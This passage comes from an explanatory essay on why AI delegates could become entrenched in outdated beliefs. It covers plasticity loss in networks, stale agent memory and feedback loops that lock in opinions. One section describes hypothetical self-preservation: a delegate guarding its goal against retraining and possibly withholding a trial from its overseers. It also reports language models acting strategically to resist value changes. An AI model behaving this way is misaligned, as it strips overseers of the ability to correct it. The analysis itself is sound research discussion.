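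Dohare and colleagues looked for the cause in a task that needed less computation, recognising handwritten digits with scrambled pixels. They scrambled the pixels the same way for every image within a task, and a new way for each of 800 tasks. As the network got worse, many of its units, the simple elements that make up a network, stopped responding. Its weights also grew larger, and the outputs of different units became more alike, so fewer of them carried separate information.

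A unit of the kind they used computes

h = max(0, w·x + b)

where x is the input, w the unit's incoming weights, b a constant and h the output. Training adjusts w according to how a tiny change in it would affect the result. If w·x + b is well below zero for every example, h is zero and a tiny change leaves it at zero, so training has nothing to work with and the unit stays dead. In one version of the experiment, up to a quarter of the units had died by the end. Researchers use the broader term "dormant" for units that are merely much less active than their neighbours.

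Large weights slow learning in a different way. Many training methods limit how far a weight can move in one step. A step of 0.001 changes a weight of 0.01 by 10 per cent, but a weight of 1 by only 0.1 per cent.

Standard techniques did not reliably help with loss of plasticity. Penalising large weights reduced it, and shrinking the weights while adding random noise nearly removed it, but both worked only within a narrow range of settings. Adam, one of the most popular training methods, made it much worse.

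Dohare and colleagues proposed a remedy called continual backpropagation, which keeps renewing a small part of the network. It scores each unit by how much it contributes to the next layer and how easily it can still change, then gives the lowest-scoring units new random incoming weights. In a layer of 2,000 units, it might replace one unit every five examples. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so the replacement barely disturbs what the network already does. The method then doesn't replace that unit again for a while, to give it time to become useful. With this method, accuracy was higher on the 5,000th pair of objects than on the first.

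In the argument about restored brains, the commenter who blamed cell ageing also maintained that deep networks don't rot, but Dohare and colleagues showed that they can, on hardware that had not aged. A learner can therefore lose flexibility through experience alone. The experiments don't show whether human brains do, because brains learn by a different procedure and dead units in a network are not dead neurons. The remedy also counts against the strongest form of Hanson's view, since it prevented this loss of flexibility with little extra computation.

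### Eight languages and a test in Vietnamese

A network that classifies small images is very different from a language model. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same loss of plasticity in models with GPT's general design. They trained eight models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters (weights), excluding those that represent individual words.

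Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained each model on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, using 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of each. They ran up to 48 of these cycles, with fresh text each time. At the end of each cycle, they copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, and then discarded it. The main training never included Vietnamese, so the test measured how well the model could learn something unfamiliar, as the language lesson would for the restored chemist.

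They measured prediction errors throughout the Vietnamese training and added them up as the area under a curve, or AUC. A model that learns faster has a smaller area. The score after cycle k is the percentage change since the first cycle:

100 × (AUC_k / AUC_1 − 1)

A negative score means the model learns Vietnamese better than it did after one cycle, and a rising score means it is losing plasticity.

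Every model's score eventually rose, meaning that its performance got worse. The models with 5 and 12 million parameters began to worsen straight after the first cycle, while the 83-million model kept improving until the seventh. Larger models gained more from experience before they began to worsen. The 314-million model's score improved by more than 1.5 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for the 53-million model.

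These effects are small and do not resemble the image network's collapse to the level of a much simpler model. Differences between languages were often large enough to hide the effects, since any model did better at Vietnamese just after English than just after Japanese. To find each turning point, the researchers had to test only after languages that helped about equally and then smooth the results.

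Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained models of the three smallest sizes, 5, 12 and 27 million parameters, on an unchanging mixture of all eight languages. These models lost plasticity too, so the loss does not require sudden changes of task, but they declined more slowly. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its starting level after 475 billion tokens of mixed text, compared with 320 billion when the languages came in turn.

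None of the usual explanations accounted for the results. In the 53-million model, more than 95 per cent of the units in one layer became dormant. But the 12-million model lost the most plasticity, and its share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle. In the 106-million model, the weights shrank during twelve of the cycles in which learning got worse.

### How far this is from the largest models

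From the turning points, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks the model has read. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8, so the delay grows less than proportionally with size.

For a model with a trillion parameters, the formula gives about 540 trillion tokens. A delegate that trained on ten trillion new tokens a year would reach that point in about 54 years. But such a model is more than 3,000 times larger than the largest one tested, and the estimate is based on eight points that do not fit the line perfectly. If the exponent were 0.7 and the line still passed through the same value at 314 million parameters, the formula would give about 200 trillion tokens. The formula also predicts only when a decline becomes measurable,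 not when it becomes serious.

Smaller models can already reach the predicted onset during training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, note that Meta trained Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. The formula puts the onset for a model of that size at nine or ten trillion tokens.

Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text and then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions. Springer and colleagues studied how longer pretraining affects a model's performance after fine-tuning. OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, kept improving throughout pretraining. After fine-tuning, though, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and its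 overall performance was back at the level of a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion. This is roughly consistent with Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' formula, which predicts that a model of this size will begin to decline at 1.8 trillion tokens.

In this case, though, the model trained for longer fits Hanson's description of systems that become "more fragile" better than it fits the picture of an expert who will not change their mind. When Springer and colleagues added the same amount of random noise to the weights of small models, performance fell more in those that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning also damaged more of what those models had already learned. Smaller changes to the weights limit the damage, but they also limit how much the model can learn. Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, possibly because it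 was too large or had not been trained for long enough.

The pace of change also matters. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026), a small network learned arbitrary labels for pictures of digits, then a new set of labels, and so on. With abrupt switches, its accuracy fell from 100 per cent to chance level after 50 sets. When Liu and Mou blended each set into the next in steps of 2 per cent, accuracy stayed close to perfect. Their networks were tiny compared with language models, and gradual change cannot fully solve the problem if models also lose plasticity on an unchanging mixture of text. An operator could still phase in new evidence slowly, but a delegate learning about a better blood-pressure drug would then spend the transition training partly on the outdated answer.

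### Sliding back towards pretraining

A model can also learn something new and then lose it again. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they acquired in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity. They compare the two sets of training data to two springs joined end to end. When later training disturbs the model, its fit to each set changes in inverse proportion to the size of that set:

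size₁ × change₁ = size₂ × change₂

If the pretraining text is a thousand times larger than the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned behaviour should shift about a thousand times as much as the pretrained behaviour. This result depends on an idealised model of training that includes an assumption about how the data are distributed.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. The models that had seen the most positive reviews turned negative fastest, and then the change slowed. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining. But the second round of training taught the models to write negatively, which explains some of the change. The idea that they were returning to an earlier state is an inference, based mainly on where the change levelled off.

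Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found a similar drift after training on harmless material. They fine-tuned models on 3,000 ordinary instructions paired with good answers, then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the rate was 2.1 per cent before this training. It rose to 12.7 per cent after training on randomly selected examples, to 18.4 per cent with the examples that produced the largest gradients (the strongest pressure to change the weights), and to only 5.8 per cent with examples that produced moderate gradients. Training on the large-gradient examples also left the model's predictions closest to those of the pretrained version.

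Leaving those examples out therefore protects earlier fine-tuning, but it could be a poor policy for a delegate that needs to revise its beliefs. An example causes a large update when the model's prediction is far from the answer given. In this study, that was often because the answer was much shorter than the model predicted, but a trial that contradicts the delegate's view could also cause a large update. A filter that removed such examples would preserve mistaken beliefs along with good behaviour.

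Neither study tested factual beliefs. If such beliefs drift in the same way, a health service might train its delegate to prefer the newer drug, later train it on billing rules, and find it recommending the older drug again.

### Going back to a younger network

Developers can save copies of a network throughout its training and return to any of them, but no one can return the chemist's brain to its state at 25. Springer and colleagues used such copies to compare the same model after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of training. A developer who finds that a model has trained for too long can go back to an earlier copy and train it on the new material from there.

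A developer can also start again with random weights and train on all the old and new data together. Dohare and colleagues describe this as the most common way to handle changing data. They also cite an experiment by Ash and Adams that comes close to the restored-brain test. A network that trained first on part of a dataset and then on all of it could end up much worse than one that trained on the whole dataset from the start, even though both had access to the same information.

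To decide when to do this, the operator needs to know whether the delegate can still learn. Looking inside the network may not be enough. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that scores well on several common measures of plasticity but cannot improve at all on a particular task. Wang and colleagues built that example by hand to prove that such a failure is possible, so it does not show how often one occurs. A more direct check, which Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used with Vietnamese, is to copy the delegate, train the copy on something new, compare it with a younger version, and then discard it. This leaves the original delegate unchanged, whereas a person whose capacity to learn is tested learns something from the test.

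To start again, the developer has to pay for the whole of training, and anything the delegate learned on the job is lost unless someone has kept it in the training data or in notes. A fresh network trained on the same old text will probably favour the older blood-pressure drug again. But the developer can remove outdated reports before training begins, whereas the chemist with the restored brain would still remember them.

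## Outdated memories in long-running agents

An agent with frozen weights can still accumulate memories through notes that record facts, events and lessons from its work. From time to time, a model merges several notes into one summary. When a new task arrives, a search program finds the few notes closest in meaning to it and puts them into the agent's context. The agent acts on what it reads there, and the outcome goes into new notes.

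Suppose a health service's AI agent checks a public registry of drug trials every Monday. One Monday the registry is busy, three requests time out, and the agent writes a note: "the trial registry has failed, use the saved copy". The registry recovers within the hour. The following Monday, the agent's memory search retrieves the note, so the agent uses the saved copy without trying the registry and never gets evidence that the note is out of date. Months later it is still recommending an older blood-pressure drug because the saved copy lacks the newer trials, although nothing in its weights favours that drug.

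*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-reinforcing error. In its example, an agent's requests to an online service time out a few times, and the agent stores the conclusion "API X failed". The agent makes the mistake when it writes the memory. "Three requests timed out at 9.10 on Monday" would have stayed true, but the agent stored a broader conclusion without the date or any indication of uncertainty.

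### Old and new notes side by side

Even when contrary evidence reaches an agent, the agent often adds a new note and leaves the old one in place. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested what a search then finds, using real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. When the question was about the current fact, a standard similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53 per cent of the 468 test facts. This is unsurprising, since a note naming the cyclist's old team matches the question about as well as one naming the new team.

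Sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first 92.5 per cent of the time. But in 97 per cent of cases the top five results still included an outdated version, and these lower results can affect a model's accuracy. Murshed compared two ways of storing notes that always produced the same first result but different results below it. When the notes showed no dates, accuracy differed between the two storage methods by 29.5 percentage points for one model and 65.6 for the other.

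Overwriting the old note removes the clutter, but only if the system can match both notes to the same fact. A system that matched full names found the current fact 97 per cent of the time. When later notes used short forms such as a surname, its success rate fell to 17 per cent.

An agent can also retrieve the right note and not use it. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports 55 difficult episodes in which the search retrieved the latest value, but the agent acted on it in only 30. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined open models that had answered with an old value, and could still recover the updated value from the models' internal activity. The models had the new information but failed to select it. In two model families, the researchers found that this happened because attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, favoured the old values.

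### When a date misleads

Dating every note seems an obvious remedy, and *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested how much it helps, using four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In half of the 300 scenarios, the models had only a stored note to go on, and they followed outdated notes 92 to 100 per cent of the time. Hu and Ramachandran call this over-trust, but a model with no other information has little reason to do anything different.

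The other scenarios are more informative because the prompt also contained the correct value from an authoritative source. For example, a calendar listed a meeting in Room B, while an old note listed it in Room A. The table gives percentages, and its last three columns come from a separate comparison of ways to present the same conflict.

| Model size (billions) | Followed a plain old note | Followed one made to look current | Correct with both items unmarked | Correct with dates and sources shown | Correct with the old item removed |
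|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 19 | 63 | 49 | 79 | 95 |
| 1.7 | 0 | 72 | 43 | 72 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 93 | 37 | 90 | 100 |
| 8 | 0 | 100 | 41 | 95 | 100 |

The largest model never followed a plain old note, but always followed one that appeared newer than the calendar. It had read the dates correctly, and a newer record should normally win, so the false date was more at fault than the model. A memory system could create such false dates itself if it dated a note by when it was last rewritten instead of when the original observation was made. Accurate dates and sources helped every model, though the two smallest still made many mistakes. All four models are far smaller than those a health service would probably use.

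### Changes that nobody announces

In those tests, the new information openly contradicted the old, but often the conflict is only implied. Someone who told an assistant that they cycle to work may mention months later that they have broken a leg, without saying that they have stopped cycling. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios of this kind and hid the two remarks in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens.

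Each scenario came with three questions. The first was whether the old fact still held. The second was a request that took the old fact for granted, such as one for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third was a request for help that depended on the fact, such as a plan for the week's commute. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 55.2 per cent correct overall, while GPT-5.4 got 15.7 per cent. The table shows Gemini's results in per cent. The first column of figures covers scenarios in which the later remark was about the same fact as the earlier one, such as where the user lives. The second covers scenarios in which it was about something else that affected the old fact, as the broken leg affects the cycling.

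| Question | Same fact changed | Related fact changed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the old fact still hold? | 92 | 69 |
| Request that assumes the old fact | 30 | 14 |
| Task that depends on the fact | 71 | 55 |

Gemini usually detected the change when asked about it, but acted on it less reliably when unprompted. It also did worse when it had to infer that a change in one fact undermined another.

Some of these failures may be reasonable. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a scorpion in a boot during dry heat, and the model is supposed to conclude that they no longer live there. A holiday would explain the scorpion just as well. A request that assumes the old fact is also new evidence for it, because a person who says they ride every day may know something the assistant doesn't. The commuting task is a fairer test, and its results show a smaller but still clear gap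 between noticing a change and acting on it.

Adding a memory system often made little difference. The best of the five existing systems was LightMem. When a new fact arrived, it looked up the three most similar notes, and Chao and colleagues found that these included the newly outdated note in 60.5 per cent of cases. LightMem marked only 3.3 per cent of those outdated notes as needing changes.

Chao and colleagues then built CUPMem, which makes this judgement explicitly. When new information arrives, it keeps each affected note, replaces it, or marks it as stale or uncertain. This raised the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent. Most of the gain came from questions that mentioned the old fact. On tasks that merely depended on it, CUPMem scored 32 and 43 per cent, below Gemini without any memory system.

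### Conclusions that outlive their grounds

A delegate's notes also build on one another. One note might record a trial that found the older drug safer for patients with weak kidneys. A second, based on the first, recommends the drug for everyone over 70, and a third records a three-year contract to buy it. If the journal retracts the trial, correcting the first note does not change the other two, neither of which mentions the trial.

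Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, address outdated memories by recording which notes depend on which. When new evidence replaces a note, their system marks the old note as superseded, any claim it supported as needing verification, and any decision based on that claim as historical. The system deletes nothing, so it can still answer questions about the past. The idea dates from the 1970s, when truth maintenance systems began storing the reasons for each conclusion and withdrawing the conclusion when those reasons failed.

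PACMI answered 99 per cent of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90 per cent for the strongest rival. Tracing dependencies may have contributed little to this accuracy. When Wang and colleagues switched the tracing off, errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). A separate step, which checks whether a question assumes something outdated, mattered much more. Without it, errors on the 100 questions with outdated assumptions rose from 3 to 50.

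The test also made tracing easy. Each case had only six old notes, and the system could show the model five entries at a time, so the model usually saw the new evidence anyway. More importantly, people had labelled in advance which notes depended on which. A working delegate would have to record those links itself as it wrote each note, and the study did not test whether it could.

### Notes that get worse with rewriting

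Condensing notes can damage them even when nothing in the world has changed. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 learn from a long series of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. They varied what the model could do with its notes and measured its accuracy after 400 steps.

| How the model kept its experience | Accuracy (%) |
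|---|---|
| Rewrote existing notes at each step | 43.2 |
| Only added notes, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0 |
| Added and deleted notes but never edited them | 64.0 |
| Only added notes, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Kept the raw records | 76.6 |

Zhang and colleagues found that forbidding rewriting in place gained 6.8 points, and that then hiding the earlier notes gained a further 20. They describe rewriting as the most damaging step, but their figures are at least as strong evidence that the damage comes from leaving old notes visible. A model that can see its old notes seems to repeat their mistakes in new ones, much as Gemma kept an answer when it could see that it had given it before.

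In one of the study's tests, GPT-5.4 began with 19 puzzles it could solve every time without notes. It then made notes on the same puzzles from the correct solutions, updating the notes after each puzzle. By the tenth round it solved only 52.6 per cent. When it instead made notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. The fall looks larger than it usually would because the test used only puzzles the model could already solve. In ten runs on a wider set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy fell from 58.5 per cent without notes to 38.5 per cent after ten rounds.

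More capable models have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues let four newer models freely inspect, revise and delete their own notes, and all four improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent without notes, peaked at 80 and ended at 68. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58 and then fell to 48, so its notes still helped somewhat.

This happens partly because condensing removes the conditions under which a lesson applies. The record of three timeouts at 9.10 on Monday might become "the registry was down", and then "the registry is unreliable". The last version omits the date that would prompt someone to check again. The expert who kept only the totals from 1,100 trials lost the same kind of information.

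An agent can also keep a false claim when it rewrites its memory, even with the evidence against the claim in view. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) follows an agent that rewrote a summary of its situation after every action in a simulated science laboratory. One summary placed the agent in the bathroom and said a metal pot held an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. The next summary corrected the room but kept the claim about the pot. The claim remained through further observations of an empty pot, then became vague and eventually disappeared. The agent never recorded that it had been wrong about the pot, and its mistake about the room later came back.

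This was a single run, which Choi and colleagues picked out afterwards, and their agents used small models. The run shows that such errors happen, but not how often. It also shows why an operator can't rely on the latest summary alone, since a claim that no longer appears there may have been refuted or merely dropped.

Keeping the raw records avoids this kind of distortion, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments it usually worked at least as well as condensing them. They don't consider it a permanent solution, because a long-running agent's records grow without limit. Raw records also go out of date, and Murshed's results show what happens when old and new versions accumulate. A delegate would need an archive that nobody rewrites and a reliable way to mark which entries are still valid.

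### Writing down the doubt

Liao and colleagues propose storing several possible conclusions with a probability for each. After the timeouts, their system, BeliefMem, could record both that the service has failed and that it is temporarily limiting requests. When a new observation supports a conclusion, its probability rises according to the formula

p_new = 1 − (1 − p_old)(1 − Δ)

where Δ is the strength of the new evidence, as estimated by a language model, and p_new can't exceed 0.99. If the first timeout gives "the registry has failed" a probability of 0.7, and two more each have a strength of 0.5, the probability rises to 0.85 and then 0.925.

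That is too confident, because the formula treats the three timeouts as independent. Timeouts within the same minute probably have the same cause, so the last two add very little evidence. BeliefMem can also lower confidence too much. When an observation supports a rival conclusion, confidence in the old one drops to 0.25, whether it rested on one observation or a thousand. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities.

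Even so, an agent with BeliefMem succeeded at 59.9 per cent of ALFWorld's household tasks, compared with 54.0 per cent for the best rival. In another experiment, the researchers selected 102 seriously mistaken notes and then supplied a mixture of true and misleading observations. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many of the notes as a system that stored one conclusion at a time.

An agent that assigns a probability to a belief still needs a reason to test it, such as an instruction to retry any failed service after a day. Without one, a delegate that is 92.5 per cent sure the registry has failed could sensibly go on using the saved copy every Monday.

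### Who can correct the notes

Like agents, people keep acting on things that are no longer true, and their stories can lose details as they retell them. But an operator can look through an agent's memory, see when each belief was added and remove the outdated ones, which nobody can do with a human expert's memory. The operator can also run the same task with and without a particular note to see whether it changes the agent's decision.

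However, deleting a note may not remove its content from the system. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that a deleted record can survive in summaries the system made from it earlier. Some systems "forget" only by ranking old notes lower, so the right query can still retrieve them. In their survey of 435 works, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 66 with forgetting it. Only 27 offered any way to roll back the effects of a bad record. A system can trace those effects only if it recorded which notes it used for each action at the time, and few systems do.

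Someone must also have permission to correct the notes and know what to look for. An official who suspected the delegate of favouring the older drug would probably search its notes for opinions about blood-pressure treatments, but the note responsible is about a website and looks routine. A better check would be to list the delegate's sources and when it last obtained something new from each.

Replacing the model would not solve the problem either. When a doctor retires, most of what they remember goes with them, including their mistakes. But if the health service installs a newer model and keeps the old notes, the new model will start with the outdated note that the trial registry has failed.

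## Entrenchment through goals, power and control over evidence

An outdated note keeps a delegate wrong by accident, and an operator who finds the note can delete it. But better memory would not remove every source of resistance. A delegate might protect its goals or never gather the evidence against its own policy, and people might rely on it so heavily that it becomes hard to replace. None of these is among the five proposed causes of experts' resistance, so each casts doubt on the premise that an AI delegate would have no other source of comparable resistance.

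### Why an agent would guard its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any advanced goal-seeking system will protect its goals unless its designers counteract the tendency. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the same paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, it would work against everything it now wants, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later made goal preservation part of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals.

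Suppose a health service's delegate aims to prevent as many strokes as possible, and the ministry wants it to give some weight to side effects. The delegate can predict that a version with the new aim will sometimes choose a gentler drug and so prevent fewer strokes, which makes the ministry's proposal a mistake by the delegate's current aim.

Guarding a goal is not belief rigidity, because such a delegate could still be entirely open-minded about facts. To prevent strokes, it needs to know which drugs prevent them, so the reasoning that leads it to guard its goal also gives it a reason to hold accurate beliefs.

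Outsiders may be unable to tell a fixed goal from a rigid belief, though, if the goal has a factual assumption built into it. A delegate whose goal is to lower blood pressure could accept a trial showing that a drug lowers it without preventing strokes, and still recommend the drug. Patients would get the same treatment from a doctor who refused to believe the trial. The delegate might also have a reason to keep the trial from the ministry if the ministry would respond by changing the goal.

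Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute Omohundro's argument in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They argue that an agent that drops a goal never acts irrationally, because by the time it fails to achieve the goal, the goal is no longer its own. They do not deny that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic responds with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a button. The critic argues that she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and knows that her choice will prevent one.

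Another participant in that discussion traces the disagreement to how an agent values the future. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t, V_0 the agent's present values and V_t the values it will have at time t. An agent could try to maximise either of these:

- By present values: E[Σ V_0(s_t)]
- By the values of the time: E[Σ V_t(s_t)]

An agent of the first kind has a reason to protect its values, because a future self with different ones will score worse by V_0. An agent of the second kind would swap its values for ones that are easier to satisfy. Marian, for example, could adopt the goal of leaving the wall alone and count every day as a success. One of the paper's authors agreed that AI systems might plausibly be of the first kind, but replied that the paper's claim is only that instrumental rationality alone gives no grounds for expecting an agent to keep its goals.

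Rational agents therefore need not always preserve their goals. But a health service that wants to prevent strokes over the next ten years needs a delegate that cares now about strokes in the tenth year, and such a delegate comes close to the first kind. In experiments, some language models have acted strategically to stop training from changing their values, though how often varies widely between models and prompts. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts, but has not yet shown, that models will become harder to steer as they become more competent. It proposes to test this by measuring how much fine-tuning it takes to reverse a trained refusal, and how much general ability the model loses as a result.

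A delegate with a reason to guard its goal also needs the means to do so. A developer can retrain a model without its agreement, so a delegate with no influence over its own training or oversight can do little about a change it would oppose. The danger grows with the delegate's power. If the health service also relies on it to assess proposed updates to the software, or to brief the ministry on whether the present goal is working, the delegate has ways to act on its objection.

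### The policy nobody tries

A delegate can fail to learn even if it isn't trying to protect anything. Suppose it chooses between two treatment policies for each patient. Thousands of cases have shown that policy A succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The delegate estimates that policy B succeeds 50 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 80 per cent. If it always picks the policy with the higher estimated success rate, it picks A for every patient. The results keep confirming its estimate for A, but its estimate for B never changes because it never sees a result for B. After a million patients, about 200,000 fewer treatments will have succeeded than if it had always picked B.

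The delegate would respond properly to evidence about B, so this is not belief rigidity, but its own choices ensure that no such evidence appears. The original belief could also have been an honest one. Even if B's true success rate were 80 per cent, there would be about a 3 per cent chance that five or fewer of the ten patients in a pilot study would recover.

A delegate that instead thought B succeeded 70 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 50, would start using B and soon discover the error. So when a delegate always takes the best-looking option, the mistakes that last are those that make an untried option look worse than it is.

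The remedy is deliberate experimentation, which means sometimes choosing B in order to learn about it. Suppose the delegate thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that B succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and a nine-in-ten chance that it succeeds about 47 per cent of the time. These average to 50 per cent. Trying B on 100 patients then costs ten successes on average, and almost certainly reveals which figure is right. If B is the better policy, each later patient's chance of success rises by 0.2. With N later patients, the trial is worth running when

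0.1 × 0.2 × N > 10, so N > 500

A doctor who expects to treat only 300 more such patients before retiring would lose by running this trial, if those were the only patients who counted. A delegate with 300,000 patients ahead of it would expect to gain 6,000 successes and lose ten. An indefinite term therefore gives a delegate a better reason to experiment than a human expert near retirement has.

That reason applies only if the delegate's goal counts later patients. If its operator rewards it for each month's results, the reward will count the ten lost successes and none of the gains. The trial also has to be longer if the delegate pools the results with a long earlier record of B. In medicine, a delegate would need patients' consent and probably a regulator's approval before assigning people to a treatment it thinks is worse, although it could recommend a trial to those who can run one, or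 study hospitals that already use B.

When a hundred hospitals decide separately, some doctor is likely to think well of B and try it, and the other hospitals can learn from the results. If one delegate decides for all hundred and has a low opinion of B, nobody tries it. This is positional entrenchment, like the effect that star biomedical researchers seem to have had on outsiders.

A related problem can protect the delegate itself from replacement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines systems that propose new versions of themselves and keep whichever scores best on a test. Luck probably raised the winner's score somewhat. If that score stands when later challengers take the same test, a better challenger can lose. For example, an incumbent whose true ability is 70 but which scored 74 appears to beat a challenger that scored exactly its true 72. The paper proposes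 this as a possible mechanism and does not isolate its effect. An operator can avoid the problem by retesting the incumbent alongside the challenger on questions that neither has faced.

### Opinions that return as evidence

A delegate can also influence its own evidence through other people. Doctors read its recommendations and come to share its views, and their opinions and prescriptions then become training data for its next version. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) gives a mathematical model of how such a loop could entrench a false belief in a whole population.

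In the model, many people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person repeatedly measures it, with random errors. The AI combines everyone's opinions and broadcasts the result, which each person combines with their own measurements. People mistakenly treat the AI's view as independent evidence, when it partly consists of what they told it earlier. They therefore count their own opinions again and pass the inflated version back to the AI, and the cycle repeats.

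Let N be the total number of agents, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each person's stated opinion, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's view as being as reliable as claimed. The critical quantity is

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

which is the factor by which an old opinion's weight grows each time it passes from the AI to the people and back. With 100 people and weights of 0.2 each way, the factor is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so an early error comes back with four times the weight, then sixteen. New measurements add to the total at a steady rate and can't keep up. Qiu and colleagues prove that above a factor of 1, the group's belief will almost surely fail to settle on the truth. If both weights are 0.05, the factor is 0.25, the echoes die away and everyone eventually gets the right answer.

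With 100 people, weights only slightly above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold, assuming the AI gives each person the same weight however many people there are. If it averages their opinions instead, so that the weights it gives 100 people add up to 1, λ₁ is 0.01 and the factor is λ₂. The belief then runs away only if people consider the AI's view more reliable than the AI claims. The model also assumes that nobody ever notices the double counting.

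Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, which held opinions on four contested topics from Reddit. Another copy summarised the group's opinions and presented itself as an authority. The group ended up close to one extreme on all four topics. The simulation shows that the loop can work in ordinary language, but it is weak evidence about people because the copies followed instructions about how far to trust the authority and received no new facts that could contradict the authority.

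For evidence from real use, the researchers analysed WildChat, about a year of conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety on those subjects fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards each of the three times a new model version replaced an old one. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed the same way, but only two were statistically significant.

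These results fit the hypothesis but do not establish it. Something else may have changed at the same time as the model versions, such as what people found the model useful for. A narrower range of topics also does not show that people agree on a false belief. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and name counteracting forces, including fact-checking and abilities that models acquire without learning from people. A drug delegate that reads trial results directly has a check of this kind, but one that learns mainly from doctors' prescriptions does not, so its operator would need to record which prescriptions followed the delegate's advice.

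### A thousand copies with one opinion

A health service could run a thousand copies of its delegate, one for each clinic. If the copies share the same weights and instructions, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a panel of five experts decides by majority, and each expert is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94 per cent of the time. If all five always make the same errors, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time, and their agreement makes its decisions look more certain than they are. Human experts' errors are never fully independent, but the experts trained in different places, under different teachers.

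The copies also have no younger cohort. A copy that the service starts today has the same opinions as one that has run for ten years, apart from whatever is in the older copy's notes. When a new idea appears, a profession usually has some members with little attachment to the old one, but a population of copies may have none.

Copying also makes correction faster. Once a developer fixes an error in one set of weights, every copy can have the fix the same day, whereas a profession may take years to abandon a discredited treatment. The risk is that nobody looks for the error, because every copy makes it. An operator can get differing answers by running models from several developers, provided those models were not trained on one another's outputs.

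### What a successor inherits

A replacement delegate may not bring a fresh view if it learned from its predecessor. Developers often train one model on another's output, a method called distillation. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that this can pass on traits that appear nowhere in the text, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and trained a "student" copy of the same model on the rest. When asked its favourite animal, the student chose cats much more often than it had before the training.

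Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it appeared with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the originals unchanged, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 12.9 per cent without one. The rate before training was 8.9 per cent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found the effect only with low-rank methods such as LoRA.

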